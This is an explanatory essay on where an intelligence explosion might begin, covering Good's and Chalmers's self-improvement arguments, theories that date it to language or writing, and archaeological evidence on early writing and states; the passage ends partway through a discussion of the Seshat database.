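# Where the intelligence explosion begins: writing, printing, computing or AI

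## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would count as its start?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which intelligence improves the means of making more intelligence, so progress speeds up. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who used it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for machines that design better machines. Most people still use it this way, and they place the explosion in the present or near future. Other writers think it began long ago, because people used language, then writing, then print to produce knowledge, and used some of that knowledge to find better ways of producing more. They see AI as a continuation of this process.

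The two camps often agree about the facts but disagree about which fact should count as a start. The historical evidence is hard to weigh until that is settled.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people could. That machine can design a better one still, and human intelligence falls further behind with each round. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers who date the explosion earlier object that this account makes a machine part of the definition of an intelligence explosion.

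In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains how a machine more intelligent than people could design one more intelligent than itself. Suppose people have built a machine more intelligent than they are. It is also a better designer, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, that includes something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument depends mainly on the move from AI+ to AI++. This move assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which Chalmers admits people might dispute, and that each machine does what it is capable of doing. A disaster, a lack of motivation or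 deliberate prevention could stop the sequence.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent machine.

In his earlier papers, Good set a lower threshold for the machine. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), it only has to be "good enough" for people to have it work on a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it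 to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed the date would be 1978, but by 1965 he said only that ultraintelligence was more probable than not within the century.

Under the weaker requirement, the loop could start before any machine met the 1965 definition, because a machine could be good enough at designing machines while people still beat it at much else. Good also expected a period when the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in close partnership, but he did not say whether progress during that period would count as part of the explosion.

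### The singularity

The related term "singularity" has a separate origin. Ulam (1957), a mathematician drafting an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. His account of the conversation does not mention thinking machines.

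Von Neumann did think about machines that make machines, though. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes his 1949 lectures on automata, or self-operating machines. He supposed that automata below a critical size can produce only simpler ones, while each automaton above it can produce others more complex and capable than itself, and that this process can become "explosive".

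The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast such intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

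He argues for a speed-up by analogy. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such trials much faster than humans do would open a similar gap, and they would presumably create still better minds in less time.

Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, and he insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Yet in the same essay he counted every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. Taken literally, that includes clay tablets and printed books, though Vinge did not draw this conclusion and placed the singularity in the future.

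### Better minds and faster minds

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion. The argument for a speed explosion goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a compressed version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the next six months, and the next three. The intervals add up to four years, and within that time speed would pass every finite level.

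None of this makes the designers cleverer. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed explosions as logically independent, since minds could improve at a steady pace or get faster without improving. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a response to Chalmers, also distinguishes speed from intelligence.

Thinking faster may not, by itself, make a mind much more intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Vinge had earlier doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight.

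Chalmers also distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", technological change so rapid that nobody can predict the consequences, from a strict sense, a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He reserves the word for Good's loop, whether or not it has either of these features.

### Doubling times and kinds of growth

Whether a loop counts as an "explosion" depends on how its pace changes. One measure of pace is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity that grows by 7.2% a year doubles in ten years.

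Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. Some superexponential growth is also hyperbolic, which means that it would reach infinity at a definite date if it continued. Mathematicians call that date a singularity. Growth is hyperbolic, for example, when the percentage rate doubles every time the quantity doubles.

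The table gives the year a quantity reaches each size under three growth patterns, each starting with a doubling time of ten years.

| Size, compared with the start | Exponential: every doubling takes 10 years | Superexponential, not hyperbolic: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 years and so on | Hyperbolic: 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| 4 times | Year 20 | Year 15 | Year 15 |
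| 8 times | Year 30 | Year 18.3 | Year 17.5 |
| 16 times | Year 40 | Year 20.8 | Year 18.8 |
| 32 times | Year 50 | Year 22.8 | Year 19.4 |
| 1,024 times | Year 100 | Year 29.3 | Year 19.98 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | Year 20 |

In the hyperbolic column, the doubling times add up to only twenty years, however many doublings there are. No real quantity can follow such a curve to its end, so the pattern has to break before the twenty years are up. Chalmers accepts a similar limit in his own argument. He grants that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. The two faster columns match for the first two doublings, so we might not be able to tell from a short record which kind of growth produced it.

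Good's loop is compatible with several of these patterns, and with no explosion at all. Chalmers imagines each machine taking two years to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent. Those two years are the generation time, the time taken by one round of the feedback loop. If neither number changes, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 14.5 years. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. If the gain stays at 10% and each machine also runs twice as fast as the last, the whole endless sequence fits into four years. Good's reasoning supports the claim that each machine can improve on the last, but it doesn't establish the size of the improvement or the time it takes, which determine the outcome.

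### Three tests for a start

Writers who date the explosion have at least three different things in mind.

The loosest standard is the existence test, under which an explosion has begun once some system improves its own means of improvement. Using this year's computers to design next year's processor passes the test, even if the new chip is only slightly better and people do nearly all the thinking. A great many other tools might pass too. Good opened his 1959 paper by remarking that people had devised tools to aid or partly replace thought for over 2,000 years, and his earliest example was Aristotle's logic. The test's drawback is that a self-improvement loop can exist for centuries without speeding anything up much.

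The autonomy test is the strictest. It requires machines to do the improving with little human work. A computer would pass if it designed its successor, ordered the parts and checked the result while its owners only paid the bills, and the successor then did the same. A company whose machines write most of the code would not pass if people still decide what to build and which results to trust. Both cases count as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build the next ones, whatever share of the work people still do. The word "little" makes the test hard to apply, since human work may shrink gradually and leave no obvious start date.

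Growth figures are most relevant to the acceleration test, which requires the feedback to raise a growth rate and keep it higher. Suppose an industry's output doubles every ten years for a century. Its engineers then start using its products to design better ones, and output doubles every five years from then on. This change would pass the test, but a three-year boom that fades would not, and neither would a lasting rise caused by a newly discovered mine. Showing the cause is usually harder than showing the rise. Yudkowsky, for one, keeps the intelligence explosion separate from economic speed-ups in general.

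Published definitions use different tests. Good's was acceleration, since he explained in a note to his 1962 paper that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science. In the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, self-improvement becomes an explosion only if it speeds up and reaches a critical level. AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) judged an argument that combines autonomy with acceleration, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and, within five years, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. The typical respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%, a figure that had barely changed since 2016.

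A process can also pass one test and fail the other. Machines that improve themselves unaided, but no faster than people managed before, would meet the test of autonomy and fail the test of acceleration. The reverse could happen too. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines hit a ceiling, the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought the ceiling unlikely, but he was willing to use the word "explosion" for a process that ran on people. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* also allows for this, because it describes each generation of "intelligent systems" creating more intelligent ones without requiring the systems to be machines.

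The candidates for a starting point span most of human history. Language, which arose at an unknown date, let people pass on in some detail what they had learned. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than five thousand years ago and let people keep records outside anyone's memory. Printing with movable type spread through Europe from the 1450s and made copies cheap. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the eighteenth century and brought powered machines into production, including the production of other machines. Electronic computers began to take over calculation in the 1940s. The latest candidate is AI research, now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors.

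## Why do some writers say the explosion began long before AI?

Several writers think the intelligence explosion is already under way, and some date it to language or even to the first brains. They see the self-improving system as a group of people together with the tools and institutions they think with. Such groups existed long before computers, so the explosion could have begun without Good's machine.

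### People and machines as one system

Tim Tyler makes the most direct case in an undated essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Tyler thinks Good was wrong to tie the explosion to an ultraintelligent machine, because a self-improving process needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. People and their machines already form such a system, which he calls "the man-machine symbiosis". Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and machines have taken over more and more of the programming. When Tyler started programming, he wrote in machine code and spent much of his time fitting programs into 32 kilobytes of memory. Software later did that work for him, and other programs now reorganise code, find errors and run tests.

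Tyler argues that networks of people working with machines design the new machines, and that both the networks and the machines keep improving. He is answering the objection that people design the machines and individual people are not getting more intelligent, so the loop is not closed. Yudkowsky conceded that Good's idea would in principle cover people who use brain-computer interfaces to design better ones, and Tyler replies that people have had such interfaces for decades, in the form of keyboards, mice, eyes and hands. This shows that a loop exists but not how much each round adds, and a better keyboard probably helps very little in designing the next one.

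Tyler traces the explosion back to the evolution of brains, which let animals simulate actions before risking them. He thinks it sped up when animals began to use their intelligence to choose mates, and again with learning from others, tools and the internet. Mate choice created the first real feedback loop in this account. Natural selection was already improving brains, but brains had little influence on how selection worked until animals chose partners intelligently and so helped to shape the brains of the next generation.

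Tyler quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in size roughly every fifteen million years, counting from the rapid spread of animal forms in the Cambrian period some 550 million years ago. That makes about 37 doublings at a constant rate, which is exponential growth. In a synopsis, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* (transcript), Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth due to a chain reaction. By that definition, bacteria multiplying in a fresh dish would qualify. The acceleration test is stricter because it requires the growth rate itself to rise. Moravec's other figure, that robot controllers double in processing power every year or two, is far faster, but it measures a different thing. Someone who believes that machines started something new could cite the same two figures.

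### Groups as units of thought

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe several intelligence explosions in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short article in *Science*. They say that each earlier explosion created a larger social unit of thought than the one before, rather than upgrading individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and the difficulty of their habitat did not have the same effect. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without any one person having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this social intelligence into institutions, which can coordinate people over longer periods than any member could.

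Their example is a Sumerian scribe who runs a grain accounting system. He has to get his entries right, but he does not understand what the system does for the economy as a whole. The system, they write, "was functionally more intelligent than he was". This is a good example of collective intelligence, because the group manages something that no member grasps. But an explosion needs a feedback loop, in which the accounts help people devise better accounts or institutions, and the example does not include one. Historians of Mesopotamia and later societies would have to establish whether writing had that effect.

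In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe a feedback loop in primates. An animal that lives in a group benefits from working out what others know and want, because it has to make friends, attract partners and get help with its young. Better brains make larger groups possible, and larger groups give their members more minds to keep track of, which again favours better brains. As evidence, they cite a correlation between brain size and troop size across primate species. In humans, the brain areas for understanding other minds also tend to be larger in people with more friends. These correlations are consistent with the loop but don't show what causes what. The claim that no earlier explosion upgraded individual brains also fits language and writing better than it fits primates, because bigger brains are an upgrade, whatever caused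 them to grow.

Evans and colleagues think that AI extends the series, because large language models learn from the accumulated record of people talking and writing to one another. They also report that the chains of thought of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resemble a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, they found that it accounted for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common. They therefore expect the next explosion to look like a growing city, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working in shifting combinations, and they say that in a sense it is already here. The experiments support their view that good reasoning is social, but did not test whether the models were helping anyone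 build better models.

### The same history without an explosion

James Evans also co-wrote an earlier *Science* article that tells much the same history but claims no explosion. In that article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents in the making. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, lets people use information that others have gathered. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, also reorganises that information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. A price, for instance, compresses a great deal of detail about who makes a product and who wants it, so buyers can act without knowing that detail. Similarly, a large model compresses an enormous amount of text into a form that people can question and rework.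 Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

A writer can put AI in this series without believing in an explosion. On this account, people come up with the new ideas, because they build models of the world, revise them and set themselves new goals. The technologies store, transmit and rearrange what people have found. A library catalogue, for example, can make a scholar more productive without improving itself. Farrell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether large models will matter as much as print did, and they mention Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. In early 2025 they judged that AI systems were still very far from the human capacity to innovate, and that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. A year later, Evans and his later co-authors put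 agents at the centre of their account, including agents that copy themselves and divide up a task. The two articles agree about where AI comes from but disagree about whether it can become a source of improvements itself.

Farrell and Shalizi, who wrote the 2025 article with two others, do give a starting date in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They write that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and they treat AI as another stage of it. By "singularity" they mean a long series of social and economic shocks, which people met by building new ways to process information at scale. They dismiss the idea of a machine that rapidly makes itself superintelligent as a myth from 1990s science fiction. Their date is much later than the origin of language because they are dating a different event.

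### How culture accumulates

When Evans and colleagues say that language let knowledge build up, they rely on the idea of cumulative culture, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello helped popularize in the 1990s. Someone invents a primitive tool, others copy it, a later user improves it, and others copy the improved version. Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way, because people keep each improvement until someone makes the next. Eventually, a group has tools that none of its members could have invented alone.

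In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018), Mesoudi and Thornton reduce the idea to four conditions: an individual or group changes its behaviour, others learn the change, performance improves as a result, and the sequence repeats. Homing pigeons appear to meet these conditions. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one pigeon learned a route home and then flew it twelve times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer, and so on for five "generations". The last pairs flew shorter routes than pigeons that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout. This improvement has a limit, because no route home can be shorter than a straight line.

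Human culture has no such obvious ceiling, partly because people combine inventions from different fields and one invention creates a use for others, as cars did for rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton report that models with recombination often produce exponential growth in the number of cultural traits. In other models, progress can slow as a culture's knowledge grows, because each newcomer has more to learn. In an influential model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a population that is too small loses complex skills because learners make copying errors and too few of them find improvements.

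The ratchet counts as a loop that improves its own means of improvement only if the ratchet itself gets better. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, describe how this may have happened. Chimpanzees learn from one another, but mostly when they do not already have a solution. In one experiment, chimpanzees that had solved a problem one way watched three others solve it differently. They kept to their own method even when the new one earned a larger reward, while human children switched. In a group that learns like this, once everyone has a method that works, nobody adopts a better one. Early stone tools fit this pattern, with little innovation over hundreds of thousands of years.

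O'Madagain and Tomasello think that deliberate teaching ended the deadlock. A teacher who needs a competent hunting partner has a reason to press a better method on someone who already uses another. They see signs of teaching in stone tools from roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. These include stone points fixed to wooden shafts, a technique that is very hard to learn by watching. Language then made teaching far more efficient. A person who demonstrates how to gut a fish cannot easily show which other fish the method suits, but a speaker can say that it works for all flatfish. Once people could put a rule into words, they could also discuss and improve it. Finally, people began to give reasons for choosing one method over another, so a good method could spread before it had become common.

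This is probably the best case for language as the start of an explosion, since each step made improvement itself work better. Much of it is inferred from stone tools and experiments on living apes and children, because teaching and talking leave no fossils. The dates also raise a difficulty. O'Madagain and Tomasello connect language with modern humans, who emerged about 200,000 years ago and lived in distinct cultural groups by 125,000 years ago. They place extremely rapid innovation in the last several tens of thousands of years, or even the last dozen or so millennia. People would then have had language for tens of thousands of years before innovation became very fast. Either a weak feedback loop or a later, separate cause would produce such a delay.

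### Language as the last major transition

The second idea behind the continuity argument comes from evolutionary biology. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life became more complex through a few major transitions in how living things store and pass on information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight they chose. Replicating molecules came together in compartments, separate replicators joined into chromosomes, and DNA and protein took over from RNA. Complex cells followed, then sexual populations, multicellular life and colonies. The eighth transition led from primate groups to human societies, which were set apart by language. Szathmáry revised the theory in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015). His new list has seven transitions, and according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* it still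 ends with human societies with language.

A transition of this kind can change what evolution can produce afterwards. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* uses chromosomes as an example. They may have spread for a mundane reason, such as reducing conflict between genes by copying them together. Organisms with chromosomes could then develop networks of genes, which opened up forms of life that separate replicators could never have reached. This resembles improving the means of improvement, except that no intelligence was involved. If language did something similar for culture, it belongs in the same series of transitions and also makes intelligence part of the process.

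Critics of the list say that language does not belong on it. According to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, the transitions also share another feature, which is that things that could once reproduce independently can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. This is true of a cell in an animal's body but not of a person in a society, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes in summarising the criticism. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika nevertheless call humanity a superorganism, and ask how many city dwellers could survive alone in the woods. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) answers this type of argument by saying that people may depend on one another completely without their society becoming something that reproduces. Societies mostly grow and spread, and seldom produce the many competing daughter societies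 that natural selection would need to build complex adaptations. He thinks relaxing the reproduction requirement would remove the theory's explanatory power, though he accepts that human history may contain major transitions in some broader sense.

Evans and colleagues claim only that each explosion created a new unit of thought, so they can reasonably answer that the scribe's accounting system can be more intelligent than the scribe without having offspring. But this answer gives up biology's explanation of why larger units work well and keep improving, which is selection among many reproducing individuals. If societies do not improve in that way, teaching, argument and deliberate design are the most likely explanations for their improvement. The major transitions then serve mainly as an analogy, and the argument has to rest on cumulative culture.

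### Which tests does the argument meet?

This argument easily passes the existence test. Teachers can teach people to teach better, speakers can discuss how to settle a question, and engineers can use computers to design computers. But so much else passes too. Tyler describes the intelligence explosion as part of a wider "technology explosion", which he says is another name for evolution, and in his synopsis he counts photosynthesis as a natural technology. Other scholars have found transitions in many places. Nejad Kourki describes a scheme by the environmental scientist Yohay Carmel with six in the history of settled societies alone, from the first farming villages to a global economic network. The biologist Eugene Koonin's list of major transitions, by contrast, ends with the main groups of animals and has no entry for people. If every item on every list is an explosion, the word means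 little more than "important change", and no evidence could count against an explosion today.

The best defence of this view is to reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for changes in how creatures find knowledge and pass it on. This excludes photosynthesis, which gave living things a new source of energy but not a better way to discover adaptations. Language still qualifies, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) cites a further reason to treat it as special. Biologists' list of the codes that living things use largely differs from their list of the major transitions, but the genetic code and human language are notable exceptions that appear on both. Writing, law and bureaucracy have a weaker claim by this standard because they extend a code that people already had.

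Nothing before AI meets the autonomy test, because people did nearly all the thinking at every stage. Tyler rejects the test. He expects machines to take over the remaining human work gradually, so he sees no moment when a new process begins.

The acceleration test is harder to apply, especially if intelligence is not a single quantity, as Evans and colleagues insist. Agüera y Arcas likewise objected to rating intelligence with any single number in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* They may well be right, but then intelligence has no single growth rate, and anyone trying to show that an explosion sped up has to measure something else, such as inventions, population or economic output. The archaeological record suggests that tools changed faster after teaching and language appeared, but it doesn't show whether feedback caused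 the change.

### Does a shared origin say anything about speed?

Evans and colleagues use history mainly to predict what form advanced AI will take. Earlier explosions were social, so they expect the next one to be social too, and they think policies aimed at a single giant mind may target a technology that never exists. Their argument includes no estimate of how fast AI will improve. A society of AI agents could improve slowly or very fast, but either way it would have grown out of human culture.

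*The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) does draw a conclusion about speed from a similar history, one of three great changes in how information spreads on Earth: life, human language and AI. Cultural evolution ran much faster than genetic evolution because ideas can pass between people without biological inheritance. People working with AI may now speed up civilisation on an even shorter timescale. The evidence for this pattern is one completed comparison, between genes and culture, and a forecast. Even so, the comparison is a useful warning against assuming that whatever grows out of earlier developments will keep their pace, since culture grew out of brains that genes had built and still evolved far faster than genes did.

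Tyler argues for a steady pace on other grounds. He thinks progress probably will not jump once slow humans are no longer involved, because machines will already be writing most of the code by then. People will want to review the machines' work for a while, but less and less often as their confidence grows.

Suppose machines need one day to produce a new version of a program, and people then need fifty days to check it. Each version takes 51 days, even though machines already do all the programming. If people suddenly stopped checking, each version would take one day, and progress would immediately become 51 times faster. Under Tyler's gradual scheme, people might review every second version, then every tenth, then every fiftieth, and the average time per version would fall to 26 days, then six, then two. Progress would then be about 25 times faster than at the start, and would approach 51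 times faster as reviews became rarer still. This gain would be spread over the time people took to relax their checks. If that took thirty years, few would call the change sudden, but a company that relaxed its checks in six months would see the whole gain in that time.

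## Did writing speed up the growth of knowledge and of societies?

The story of the Sumerian scribe does not show whether keeping records helped people find better ways to keep records and gain knowledge. There is direct evidence on this question because archaeologists have thousands of the earliest written tablets and can compare societies that wrote with those that did not.

### From clay counters to script

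In Mesopotamia writing grew out of accounting. Denise Schmandt-Besserat, in *Tokens and Writing*, traces it to small clay tokens that people used as counters between about 7500 and 3000 BC. Cones, spheres and disks stood for measures of grain, and a tetrahedron stood for a unit of labour. She counts 350 subtypes of token by 3300 BC in cities such as Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq. Some were shaped like the garments, vessels or tools they represented.

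Officials also began to seal tokens inside hollow clay balls, which probably recorded debts. *Tokens, Writing and (Ac)counting* (Wilding, Rowan and colleagues, 2017) describes how they pressed each token into the outside of the ball. The marks showed what was inside, so the tokens became unnecessary. Flat tablets with the same marks replaced the balls, and scribes added a sign for the kind of goods. Full writing appeared at Uruk around 3300 BC. Because the goods now had their own sign, scribes could use the same number signs to count anything. According to Science News, the mark of a cone, once a measure of grain, came to mean 1, and the mark of a sphere came to mean 10.

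Michalowski (1993) disputed this account in *Tokenism*, a review of Schmandt-Besserat's main book. He argued that the tokens vary too much, and come from too wide an area and too long a period, to be a real system, whose signs would recur in regular patterns. He also doubted that literacy developed out of numeracy. The numerical part of the account is better supported, because the marks on the clay balls match the number signs on the earliest tablets. The claim that signs for words came from tokens too is less certain. People kept using tokens after they had writing (Biblical Archaeology Society, *World's oldest accounting system withstood invention of writing*).

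*Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) lists four other places where people invented writing independently (Egypt, China, the Indus Valley and Mesoamerica) and Easter Island as a probable fifth. It dates writing in China to 1400–1200 BC and in Mesoamerica to 600–500 BC. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert (2022), in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, say an inscribed block from Mexico may date from as early as 1000 BC. They consider the American invention the only one whose independence is undisputed. Maya and Aztec rulers used writing to advertise their deeds and family connections, and early Egyptian writing was largely ceremonial, so accounting was not the main purpose everywhere.

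### What writing adds to speech

Culture accumulates only if people pass on what they know without losing too much of it. If 95% of the details in a body of knowledge survive each retelling, only about 36% are left after twenty retellings. With a written text, the twentieth reader can go back to the original, or to a copy that someone has checked against it. Thucydides describes an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent home a letter because he did not trust a series of messengers to repeat his report correctly.

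Written records also make it easier to catch mistakes. An official can compare a delivery with last month's entry, add up a column twice, or notice a blank in a table. The scribes of Uruk left several thousand administrative texts, along with lists of words that put related things side by side, as conversation seldom does.

Third, writing lets people manage affairs at a distance and over long periods. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued that credit, shareholding and titles to land depended on documents, and that written law allowed courts to separate law from custom. Benati and colleagues cite an estimate that the farming covered by Uruk's accounts grew roughly tenfold after writing appeared. That figure may partly reflect officials recording more of what farmers already produced.

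The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe thought writing also helped clerks with spare time to develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy. This comes closer to an intelligence explosion, since arithmetic and geometry are themselves tools for finding things out. Writing itself also improved. The first scripts took years to learn. By the late third millennium BC, scribes were writing Semitic languages with signs for syllables. Alphabets of consonants followed, and the Greeks added vowels early in the first millennium BC. Each change made reading easier to learn, but the sequence from Uruk to the Greek alphabet took more than two thousand years.

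### Did literacy change how people think?

In 1963, Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt made the bolder claim that the spread of alphabetic writing in ancient Greece laid the basis for new categories of understanding and new logical operations. Goody later added that lists and other visual arrangements encourage forms of classification that speech does not. If they were right, writing improved people's thinking as well as their records. Cole and Cole use "Goody myth" for the extreme version that people attribute to him, in which literacy by itself turns static societies into fast-changing ones full of rational, modern thinkers.

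The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole raised two objections in *Unpackaging literacy* (1978). Historical evidence shows that a culture changed, but it doesn't show what happened in individual minds. And even if people needed writing to invent some way of reasoning, later generations may learn it through conversation. The experiments of the time could not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield found that Wolof children who went to school gave more abstract explanations of how they had sorted pictures than children who did not, but school teaches much besides reading.

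Scribner and Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned it from one another, outside school. *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) describes questionnaires and tests given to more than 700 Vai adults, including the kinds of sorting and reasoning tasks on which earlier researchers had based their claims about literacy. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better on any of these measures than people who could not read.

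A second set of tests measured whether literacy had a narrower effect, on people's ability to analyse language. Participants had to separate a thing from its name, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, define words, and draw conclusions from syllogisms. Readers of the script did slightly better on some of these tasks, such as explaining grammatical errors, but not on the whole set. Scores on the tasks were also almost uncorrelated, which is evidence against the idea that literacy improves a single underlying skill.

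Scribner and Cole concluded that researchers should treat literacy as a practice and study what people do with it. Vai readers wrote between one and forty letters a month, recorded gifts at funerals and kept business accounts. Few used the script for scholarship, so the study cannot rule out larger effects in people who spend years reading and writing arguments. Kohler and colleagues say that brain research now abundantly supports Goody's idea that literacy reorganises the brain, but a reorganised brain need not reason better in general.

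The Vai can also be compared, less formally, with their neighbours. Apart from being mostly Muslim, they were nearly indistinguishable from them in economic activity, social organisation and material culture. A century and a half of writing had given the Vai no obvious economic lead. One small society proves little, but this case suggests that any large effect of writing comes from institutions that use the records. In the ancient world, the obvious candidate is the state.

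### Did writing create states or follow them?

The Inca in South America and the Asante in West Africa built large states without writing, so writing is not necessary for a state. But it may have made states more capable. Benati and colleagues tested this with 32 self-governing communities in Mesopotamia and western Iran between 3500 and 2900 BC. Those that developed writing built more and larger government buildings and were more likely to have several levels of officials. The study found no effect on military power.

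Benati and colleagues acknowledge that capable governments may have been more likely to adopt writing, so they also looked at where it spread after Uruk. Writing spread to communities under religious elites, while those under clan-based elites kept their older methods of accounting. A community's size and its distance from Uruk did not explain the pattern. Benati and colleagues suggest that temples employed many unrelated people and needed formal ways to hold them to their obligations. The same temple organisation may therefore have produced both the tablets and the buildings, which makes it harder to treat writing as an independent cause.

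The political scientist David Stasavage estimated in 2021 that writing affected the origins of states about as much as having land suited to cereals did. He also linked writing to the emergence of officials and formal taxes. Benati and colleagues object that most of his observations describe societies between 1800 and 1950, thousands of years after the first states.

Mayshar and colleagues (2019) argue that hierarchies and states arose where people came to rely on grain, because an emerging elite could tax it. Productive farming alone was not enough, and many regions that grew roots and tubers never developed complex hierarchies. Opie and Atkinson, in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, explain that grain is easy to tax because it grows above ground, ripens at a predictable time and keeps well.

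In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to work out the order in which grain farming, taxation, writing and states appeared in 868 cultures. They placed the cultures on a family tree of languages and used a statistical model to infer when each trait appeared along its branches. Grain farming most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, which we would expect if officials adopted it to record them. The model's assumptions limit what the results can show about causes, and some of the results rest on small samples.

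These studies are reasonably consistent with each other if taxation encouraged writing and writing then helped officials run larger administrations. A larger administration could pay for more scribes, schools and archives, creating a feedback loop. However, the studies all measure government, not the growth of knowledge.

### Size and record-keeping in 285 societies

The largest test of the link between writing and growth uses Seshat, a database in which researchers score historical societies on more than 1,500 variables. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) analysed 285 polities from 30 regions, dating from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. Many appear at more than one date, giving 414 data points.

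An earlier team had condensed 51 of the variables into nine scores, including population, territory, size of the capital, writing, kinds of text, and money. It then applied principal component analysis, a method that combines correlated scores into a few new scales. The first scale accounts for 77% of the variation and roughly measures overall complexity, because all nine scores rise along it. Shin and colleagues looked at the second scale, which accounts for only 6%. A society scores high on it if its writing, texts and money are advanced for the size of its population and territory, and low if they are undeveloped for that size.

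They arranged the societies from least to most complex and averaged the second scale over groups of similar complexity. The average first falls, then rises, then falls again. They interpret this to mean that small societies mostly grow in size until they reach a "Scale Threshold". Beyond it, record-keeping and exchange improve faster than size grows. After an "Information Threshold", size again grows faster. Societies near the first threshold, such as Iceland in AD 1000, have a median population of about 23,000. Societies near the second, such as Latium in 700 BC, have a median of 87,000. Populations vary widely at both thresholds, and the typical size ranges of the largest towns overlap.

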